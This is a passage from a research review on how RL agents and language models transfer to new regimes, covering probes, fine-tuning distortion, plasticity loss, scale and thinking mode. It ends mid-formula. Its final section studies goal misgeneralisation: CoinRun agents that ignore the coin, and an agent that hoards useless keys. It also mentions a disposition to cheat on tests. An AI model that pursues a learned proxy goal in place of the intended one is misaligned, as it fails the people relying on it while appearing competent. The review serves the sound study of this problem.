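To test whether an agent uses a probed representation, researchers can change the activations along the probed direction and see whether behaviour changes. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its weights for a suitable direction of movement at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. For routes along which the agent pushes a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The box intervention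 was much weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random vectors. These results show that the agent uses these representations to choose its route.

### A good map and a lost driver

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-studied case of behaviour failing after a small change. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, each network predicts the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets.

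Nearly all predicted turns were legal. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-route network and 99% for the random-walk network, compared with 10% for an untrained one. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the network still produced a valid route.

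| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

They concluded that neither network had a coherent map. Even the random-walk network failed another of their tests about half the time. Two rides that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, but the network often accepted a continuation after one ride and rejected it after the other. The street map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that could not physically exist.

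Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and found that it did have an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. By comparing new activations with these averages, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections at least nine times out of ten. Further probes showed that the network also represented the streets. Given an intersection and a move, these probes found the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves.

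To check that the network uses this map, the researchers edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position. They chose two intersections one move from the destination, each requiring a different move to get there. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. The network then made the correct move for the second intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when the edit used random intersections. Directions from an ordinary linear probe worked in at most 59% of trials, although that probe read the position almost as accurately, so the best direction for reading a quantity may not be the one the network relies on.

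The routes broke down because the network represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the directions that represent them overlap. The signal for the true intersection weakens late in a long ride when the taxi is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network chooses a move that is legal there but may not be legal where the taxi is. Many of these errors do no harm, because the intersections whose directions overlap most usually allow the same moves.

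When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every move, success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. The share of long rides without detours that contained no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. So the network still had its map of the streets, and some of the failures came from losing track of its position. Over a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so there may be other causes. A smaller network trained on random walks had a map of similar quality but completed 78% of its detour rides, because it lost track of its position only a third as often.

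The shortest-route network never learned most of the map. The averaging method reached 90% accuracy for only 13% of its intersections, and the street probes were right for 24% of moves. (The earlier probe's 91% was an average over rides, which probably pass through busy intersections more often.) Both networks produce invalid routes after enough detours. The shortest-route network needs more varied routes to learn from, but the other already has a good map that it sometimes misreads, so better position tracking would help it.

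### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Some of the same researchers tested a network's knowledge by teaching it a related task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect (an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, with 1% of the true forces as examples. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

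*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had learned to predict orbits by way of Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn this. Instead, its force predictions were poor.

They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

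Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network receives its input. The network divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and starts with an unrelated code for each one, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned codes with an *R*² of only 0.86. This imprecision makes it hard for the network to calculate distances, and harder still to calculate forces.

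They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions each network received as input. The table shows how accurately linear probes recovered two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions visible | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees many past positions can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it. A network that sees only two can't, and force becomes the clearest quantity in its activations. The networks that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by prediction error would favour a network that represents the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They used probes without interventions, so their evidence shows what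 information each network contains, but not whether its predictions depend on that information.

Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what a network may learn in place of the full state. Vafa and colleagues took networks that usually predicted legal moves and fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. The network had kept enough information to choose a legal move, which is all its original training required. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves, but it can still tell them apart. Among several types of network, those that relied more on the true board did better at new tasks, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

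### Using a probe in another regime

If a probe trained in one regime still works in a neighbouring one, the network probably represents the quantity similarly in both. The taxi network was trained on rides that typically began nine moves from the destination. On longer test rides, which typically began 32 moves away, the probe could still read the taxi's intersection with 99% accuracy. In Sokoban, the probes still showed sensible plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared during play, though these were selected examples, not measured success rates.

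The evidence is weaker for language models. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The regimes were three kinds of prompt, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or irrelevant rambling. A probe used the activations just before the model's first word to predict whether its answer would be correct. Vera scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Scores often fell when he tested a probe on the other kinds of prompt, and he concludes that the prompts change how a model encodes the information.

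Many of these probes had learned little that could transfer. Each combination of model and question set had only 200 questions, 40 of them for testing, while each probe had tens of thousands of input features. The probes fitted their training questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 or more. On new questions, the 95% interval lay above chance in four of nine combinations for direct answers and two of nine for step-by-step reasoning. Only Qwen2.5 on the multiple-choice test ARC-Challenge met this standard under both prompts.

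Whether a model answers a question correctly also depends on the prompt. Llama 3.1 answered 19% of one set of mathematics questions correctly when it had to answer directly, and 79.5% when it could reason first. A probe that has learned which questions are too hard for the model to answer directly may therefore poorly predict its errors after reasoning, even if the model represents the questions' difficulty identically in both cases.

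Probes might also help adapt an agent to a regime with new rewards. If the agent's current goal has its own direction in the activations, adding the direction for another goal might redirect the agent without further training. Researchers tried this with a 5-million-parameter agent for Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes predicted the agent's supposed goals accurately, but so did probes given only the raw observation, because a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Adding the probed directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. Without these two checks, the probes' accuracy would have looked like evidence of an internal goal.

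Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on single objectives, such as hunting cows, and then transplanted some of the altered weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original perform as well as the copy. But each objective needed its own transplant, so the agent seems to have a separate habit for each goal. The researchers found no general planner that could be redirected to a new goal.

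### Training only the readout

A linear probe can also be used to transfer a pretrained network to a new task. The developer freezes the network and trains only a new linear readout on its activations. The usual alternative, full fine-tuning, adjusts every weight. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on image classification, using ten test sets that differed from the training images, for example sketches in place of photographs. They also tried training the readout first and then fine-tuning everything. The table shows average accuracies, with the last row calculated from the reported improvements over full fine-tuning.

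| Method | Images like the training ones | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Readout first, then full fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Full fine-tuning was slightly better on familiar kinds of images and clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar images would have picked full fine-tuning, even though it transferred worse.

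A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A courier's network has to predict delivery times, and every kilometre takes two minutes, in the city or in the country. Pretraining has already given it a useful feature, the total distance:

feature = 1 × city km + 1 × country km

The new readout multiplies this feature by a number that starts at zero. All the training deliveries are in the city. If training changes only the readout, the number rises to 2 and the predictions are right everywhere.

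Full fine-tuning changes the weights inside the feature along with the readout. Gradient descent in small steps ends with a readout of about 1.25 and a city weight of about 1.6, whose product is the correct 2 minutes per kilometre. The country weight stays at 1 because no training delivery involved the country. The network therefore predicts about 12.5 minutes for a 10-kilometre country trip, instead of 20. Training has distorted a feature that was correct at the start. If the readout is trained first, the error is already zero when full fine-tuning begins, so the feature's weights don't change.

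Real networks behaved much as this account predicts. Full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, and training the readout first made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not help. Freezing the network helps on new images only if its features are good and those images differ a lot from the training ones. With weaker pretrained features, or a test set very close to the training set, full fine-tuning could do better on the new images too.

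This explanation doesn't directly apply to language-model agents. The distortion in Kumar and colleagues' analysis comes from fitting a new output layer and the features together, whereas post-training normally keeps the model's existing output layer, which already works. Agents' performance drops in WebShop or ALFWorld after training elsewhere may look similar, but they need a separate explanation.

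The orbit experiment's result has another possible explanation. The network had to predict forces, a new kind of output, and if fine-tuning adjusted the whole network to a small set of examples, it may have damaged features that would have helped. Training only a readout on the frozen network would test this. The blurred coordinates suggest that this readout would also perform poorly, but failure after full fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the knowledge was missing beforehand.

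### Changes that a steady score hides

The taxi network kept its knowledge even though its behaviour failed. An agent can also lose knowledge while its training score stays the same. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, trained agents on a task that begins with a cue showing which of two situations they are in. After a delay with distractions, the agents have to act on an observation that is the same in both situations, so the right choice depends on remembering the cue.

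Once the agents had learned this, Galozy kept training them with one situation occurring 98% of the time. Their reward under those conditions stayed close to the maximum, but their internal states in the two situations grew more alike, and their performance fell when he reversed the proportions. Like the agents in the icy maze, they had stopped using a signal they rarely needed in their usual conditions.

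Galozy also proves a limit on how well such an agent can do. Let ε be the difference between its action probabilities in the two situations, added up over all actions, and let Δ be the cost of a wrong action. If the agent can meet the two situations in any proportion, its worst expected reward falls short of the maximum by at least

Δ(1 − ε) / 2

An agent that acts the same way in both situations has an ε of zero, and in the worst case it incurs at least half the penalty for a mistake. But if the situations occur 98% and 2% of the time, always choosing the action suited to the common one incurs only 2% of that penalty on average, so the problem barely affects the training score.

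Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, detect internal changes without choosing a quantity to decode. A susceptibility measures how the effective complexity of one part of a network would respond if a particular starting position became slightly more common. A large value suggests that this part matters for acting from that position. They followed an agent as it learned to find cheese in a grid. Its susceptibilities kept changing after its policy had become optimal and almost stable. Two clusters of starting positions merged into one, and the values shrank overall. Two checkpoints from this period would get almost the same score and choose almost the same moves, although their networks are organised differently.

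## How changes in capacity affect transfer

An agent can fail in a new regime because its network is too small to represent what the regime requires. A large enough network can also fail if earlier training has made it hard to change, or if it has too little computation to work out what to do before it must act. These limits are easy to confuse because each can produce the same low score.

| Change | What differs | What stays the same | Transfer mainly affected |
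|---|---|---|---|
| A larger network | Number of layers, or of units in each | Ideally, the training data and method | Zero-shot and fine-tuning |
| Lost plasticity | The weights that earlier training left behind | The network's size | Fine-tuning |
| More computation when acting | Length of the reasoning or search | The weights | Zero-shot |

### Larger networks

When Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, they trained one network design at one, two and four times its normal width on 500 levels of each game. Quadrupling the width gives about sixteen times as many parameters. The wider networks learned faster and did significantly better on unseen levels, although the gains were larger in some games than in others. A small network of a type common in Atari research almost completely failed to train.

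That result suggested that many researchers' networks were too small. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because a network that learns its training levels better may also score better on new levels without carrying over a larger share of its skill.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) varied depth instead, from 4 to 1,024 layers. Networks for simulated robots usually have two to five. The agents used contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. The network learns to tell which later states come from the same attempt as a given action, and the agent then chooses actions that seem likely to lead to its goal. The table shows how many of an episode's 1,000 time steps the agent spent near the goal in six of the ten tasks.

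| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easier pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant", big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The improvement in the last row is about a thousandfold, but only because the shallow agent scored almost nothing. The deep agent spent just 6% of its time near the goal.

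Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with a 16-layer network walked there. With 256 layers, a humanoid learned to vault over a wall that blocked its way in a maze. Depth also mattered more than the number of parameters. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared the two, 8 layers of 256 units beat 4 layers of 2,048 units.

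Wang and colleagues tested how network depth affects transfer. They trained an ant agent in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from its starting point, then tested it on goals farther away, up to the maze's full span of 6 units. To succeed, it had to join short routes it knew into longer ones it had never practised. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, those with 16 had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal.

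### Richer features or easier memorisation

A larger network can represent features that a small one cannot, and it is often easier to train. But it can also store more details of individual training levels. This can make the agent's actions more specific to each level, which loosens the bound on the generalisation gap that Garcin and colleagues used.

The ant mazes provide some evidence that the deeper network learned richer features. The 4-layer network rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance from the goal, even when a wall stood in between. The 64-layer network's ratings followed the layout of the corridors, which an agent needs to know to reach new goals in the same maze.

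However, deeper agents also explored more, so they may have done better only because they had better data. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect all the experience while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from its records. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. With a shallow collector, both learners did about equally badly. Extra capacity therefore helped even when the data was the same, but only if that data covered enough of the environment.

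The CoinRun results fit this. The deeper network had no advantage on unseen levels after training on 100 levels, but it had a clear one after training on 1,000.

Adding layers does not reliably improve performance. Standard algorithms such as SAC and TD3 did no better, and sometimes worse, with more than 4 layers. When contrastive agents learned from a fixed set of recorded experience, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered performance in two of three environments. Memorisation could explain this, but Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

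### Size in pretrained models

The study by Xi and colleagues is still the closest thing to a controlled comparison for language-model agents. Their 3B and 7B models improved by almost the same small amount in unseen environments. In the physics tests by Ran and colleagues, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar regimes was smaller for a larger Gemma 4 model but bigger for a larger Granite 4.2 model.

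Robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models can transfer worse as they grow. *CLAP* (2026) reports that after 17,000 steps of training to predict robot actions, scores outside the training conditions fell from 34.5 to 32.9 and then 30.6 as the underlying model grew. It attributes this to larger models having more entrenched patterns from pretraining, which bare action prediction fits poorly. The training was supervised, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do. Performance still generally improved with size in most categories, which suggests that the training method partly determines whether a larger model's knowledge survives.

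### Networks that become hard to change

Reinforcement learning keeps changing what a network has to fit. As the agent improves, it reaches new states and can expect more reward from old ones, so its earlier predictions go out of date. Each round of fitting begins with the previous round's weights, which can be a poor starting point.

One cause is easy to see in a common type of unit, the ReLU. It adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs *z* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the unit's incoming weights in proportion to

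(error signal) × (1 if *z* > 0, otherwise 0) × (input)

If earlier training has made *z* negative for every input the agent now meets, this product is always zero. The unit outputs zero and its incoming weights stop changing, however large the agent's errors become. A network with many such units has lost some of its plasticity, although it has as many parameters as before. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills but may still learn new ones easily.

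Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured capacity loss directly. They took snapshots of Atari agents during training, trained each snapshot to fit an arbitrary new function for 50,000 steps, and recorded the remaining error. In most games, later snapshots did modestly worse. In a simpler test, networks had to fit 30 arbitrary functions of the same 1,000 images, one after another. Small networks got worse at this, while networks with about a million parameters got better. Larger size therefore helps a network stay able to learn new functions, at least when the network is very large for its task.

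Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on five Atari games in rotation using Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The agent played each game for 20 million frames per visit and kept its weights throughout. It did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most games, it learned more slowly and finished with lower scores, and eventually it stopped improving. A fresh agent would have done better, so the transfer was negative even after plenty of further training.

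In a longer rotation of ten games, the network's weights changed only 20% as much on the tenth visit to the game Alien as on the first, although the errors were large. In the layers that estimate the value of states and actions, fewer than 1% of units were still active.

Abbas and colleagues also rotated the agent through variants of the three games that Rusu and colleagues had used. In Breakout, performance deteriorated, most of all in variants that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on each return and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all variants but one. Nearby regimes can therefore damage plasticity too, but they don't always do so. (Each curve averages only five runs, because some experiments took 50 days.)

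Changing a single condition can reduce an agent's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The agent's own changing behaviour had varied its data enough to cause the problem.

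### Old features that are half useful

Earlier training can also harm performance in unseen situations while leaving training scores almost intact. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with image classification, where they could control the data exactly. For the first 1,000 passes through the data, they gave the network wrong labels or only some of the images, and gradually corrected this. They then trained it on the full, correct data for another 1,500 passes. Its accuracy on the training images ended up almost normal, but its accuracy on new images stayed well below that of a network trained on correct data throughout.

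The researchers suspected that the network was reusing old features that were good enough for the training images but not general, so they varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Features that allowed only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, presumably because the network replaced them, but features that allowed about 60% caused a marked drop in performance. This is also evidence that dead units were not the main cause here, since the networks with the least useful early training recovered well.

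If the same holds for agents, a somewhat similar earlier regime could do more lasting harm than an unrelated one. That would complicate the usual expectation that transfer improves with similarity. But the evidence comes from images, and the Freeway agent benefited from practising similar variants.

### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tried several ways to keep networks adaptable or to repair their features.

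| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CReLU (Abbas and colleagues) | Passes on the negative part of *z* as well as the positive part, so one of them is almost always active | On later visits, the agent learned at least as well as a fresh one in five Atari games |
| InFeR (Lyle and colleagues) | Adds extra outputs and keeps them close to scaled versions of their starting values | Higher scores on average across 57 Atari games, but slower progress in some |
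| L2 regularisation (Dohare and colleagues) | Shrinks all weights a little at each step | The ant largely stayed able to adapt to new friction |
| Continual backpropagation (Dohare and colleagues) | Regularly resets a few little-used units | With slight L2 regularisation, the ant kept improving on a constant floor |
| ITER (Igl and colleagues) | Periodically trains a fresh network to imitate the current agent, then replaces the agent with it | Higher average scores on unseen levels of six Procgen games |

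Continual backpropagation scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. It resets the units with the lowest scores and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one image experiment, it reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates.

ITER provides the clearest evidence that a network's features can cause poor generalisation. In the Procgen game Climber, it raised scores on unseen levels without raising training scores. In the image experiment, a fresh network trained to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images became as accurate on new images as a normally trained one. The damaged network's answers were good enough to train another network, although its own features generalised badly.

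These remedies can preserve the ability to learn without preserving what the agent learned. With CReLU, the Atari agent still had to relearn each game from scratch at every visit. InFeR also restricts how far the network can change, and it slowed the agent down in some games. In those games, doubling the width of one layer reduced the disadvantage or even reversed it.

A technique can also help one kind of transfer and harm another. Farebrother and colleagues recommended both weight decay (a form of L2 regularisation) and dropout for transfer between Atari variants. In Dohare and colleagues' tests, L2 regularisation often protected plasticity, but dropout made plasticity loss worse.

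### Plasticity in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. They rotated through eight languages, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per turn. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned.

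At first, training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it less well. The smallest got worse immediately after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh. For a model with *P* parameters, the decline began after roughly

*T* = 1.3 × 10^(−5) × *P*^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the number of parameters therefore delays the decline by about 77%, which is less than double. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with an earlier finding that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

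Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed together, so plasticity loss doesn't require abrupt changes. But the effects were small, often around one percent, and the formula is extrapolated for models above 314 million parameters. The experiment involved only ordinary text prediction. It doesn't explain the losses of the language-model agents after RL post-training, which appeared without any further training in the new environment.

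The causes of the decline remain uncertain. Inactive units, large weights and poorly functioning attention (the mechanism these models use to select relevant text) all became more common in some models, but none consistently correlated with the decline. In reinforcement learning, *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causal mechanisms and another remedy, Sample Weight Decay, which developers can add to existing algorithms.

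### More computation before acting

Extra computation when an agent acts, such as KataGo's search or thinking mode, does not change the agent's weights. Thinking can vary by degree, and *HRBench* (2026) treats it as an adjustable limit on the number of reasoning tokens.

Without written reasoning, a model must choose the first word of its answer after a fixed number of internal steps, so a habit from training can easily decide the outcome. When the model reasons in writing, it can use one intermediate result to work out the next. It can check whether a formula's conditions hold, or reread a tool's description and reject its first idea. This can help when the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. A larger network may know more and have better habits, but it still can't check them if it must answer immediately.

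In Ran and colleagues' physics tests, with thinking turned off, Gemma 4 E4B lost 57 points outside the familiar regime and the larger Gemma 4 31B lost 28. Turning thinking on reduced the 31B model's loss to 13 points, but it increased the loss for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and the 8B version of Granite 4.2.

A result from ALFWorld shows why the gap alone can mislead. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-4B on tasks like those in ALFWorld's training set and on tasks that differ from them.

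| Qwen3-4B | Similar tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, without thinking | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Prompt only, with thinking | 50.7% | 29.9% |
| After imitating demonstrations | 85.0% | 83.6% |

Thinking more than tripled success on both sets, but the gap between them grew from 5 points to 21. In the first two rows, the model had not yet trained on ALFWorld's tasks, so the gap can't be a failure to transfer that training. The second set may have been harder for the model. Imitation training nearly removed the gap, which one would not have predicted from comparing thinking modes.

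Thinking also fails when the model doesn't question a misleading cue. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking on and off. A source with a plausible description of its methods influenced the models about equally whether its statistics were valid or impossible, and thinking did not help them tell the difference.

### Extra attempts after training

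Another way to spend computation is to make many attempts, provided that something can recognise a correct one. Whether this helps in a new regime depends on what training has done to the agent's range of strategies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified model in which reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that training favours, in their original proportions, and removes the rest. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is then

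(original probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) / (original probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose that a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that training eliminates C without changing the ratio of A to B. If a new task requires B, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If the task requires C, the chance falls to zero however many attempts the model makes, whereas the original model would have used C at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

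Cheng and colleagues trained a 14B Qwen3 model on mathematics and sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's sample. Across their tests, training most often raised the success rate with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

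### Is thinking ever really off?

Comparing a model with thinking on and off keeps the weights the same. However, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that released models with both modes still write longer answers with thinking off than ordinary instruction-trained models do, and still include some reflective remarks. The comparison may therefore understate the value of thinking.

Training can make the modes even less distinct. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the improvement from reinforcement learning with thinking off to reasoning that leaks in from thinking mode. A model may therefore do better in a new regime because it now uses more computation there, not because it has learned a more general skill. Reporting answer length alongside scores would help detect this.

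### Comparing models of different sizes

Comparing released models is a poor way to measure the effect of size, because larger models have usually also seen more data and may have had different post-training. These other differences can affect transfer even when models are nearly the same size. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14B Qwen3 model and a 12B Gemma 3 model with the same reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. The models came from different developers, and only the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions.

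Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training every size on the same languages in the same order, with the same width-to-depth ratio and a learning rate suited to each size. Experiments with agents need another control, because a larger agent may explore differently and so collect different data. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by using shared records. Experiments with pretrained models also need a baseline for each size, measured before post-training.

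Researchers comparing networks of different sizes have to choose between giving them equal data and giving them equal computation. Wang and colleagues' 64-layer humanoid agent took 11 hours to train, compared with 1.5 hours for the 4-layer one. With equal computing time, the 4-layer agent could have practised about seven times as much, which might have changed how the two compared.

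## Experiments on whether goals and dispositions transfer

When an agent scores poorly in a new regime, it has often lost some of its skill, but it may instead have kept the skill and used it for the wrong purpose. For example, a delivery robot that drives flawlessly to last week's address has transferred its driving skill but not its goal.

Here, a goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour reliably brings about in varied situations. A disposition is a broader tendency, such as honesty or a habit of cheating on tests, that can appear in many tasks.

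### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether CoinRun agents seek the coin or just run right. They trained the agents with the coin in its usual place, then put it in random reachable places in the test levels. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

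Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, since agents received 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated varied training levels but put the coin in the same place in each, so training on more of them would not have helped.

The researchers then trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. The incentive was surprisingly small, because ignoring the coin could lose an agent at most 2% of its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Those agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

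A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the mouse kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The mice did better as the region grew, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

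An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a displaced coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it less often than this baseline, which might mean that the coin attracted them weakly. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar small advantage in its own agent, but suggests that the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. It also reports that an agent could learn the right goal from images of 50 altered levels, without reward information for those levels.

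### Which goal did the agent learn?

The CoinRun agent might simply be running right, or it might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through.

PPO, the algorithm used here, trains an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But the agent ran straight past that spot, so anyone who had inferred its goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

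Two other experiments show different ways for a goal to go astray.

- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. It had come to treat a means as an end.

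Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish competent agents with the wrong goal from incompetent ones. In a small grid, they calculated how probable an agent's moves would be if it were heading for some square, and how probable if it had no goal. They put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old location, and at 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they had to judge the behaviour by eye and with tests like the permeable wall.

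### Predicting the goal from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what an agent will pursue in a new situation from a description of its training. They trained 298 agents to reach an object in small random mazes. Each goal object was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. Some agents trained on one goal, and others on two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward.

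Brown and Young tested the agent in mazes that each contained two objects, and recorded which one it reached first, if either, over 100 attempts. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, which made 276 pairs.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had rewarded consistency. Brown and Young used each agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs to score every object, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The choices also depended on the whole training history, with agents keeping some attraction to their first goal after training on a second. An earlier goal could also block a later one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, presumably because going for red objects already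 worked.

Brown and Young's model describes each agent with just ten numbers, from which it calculates a value *v* for every object. For a maze with objects A and B,

probability of reaching A first = e^(*v*_A) / (e^(*v*_A) + e^(*v*_B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither. In the model, training on a single goal raises that goal's value to a fixed target, which came out at 1.43 when Brown and Young fitted the model to their data. The values of other objects change according to how similar they are to the goal:

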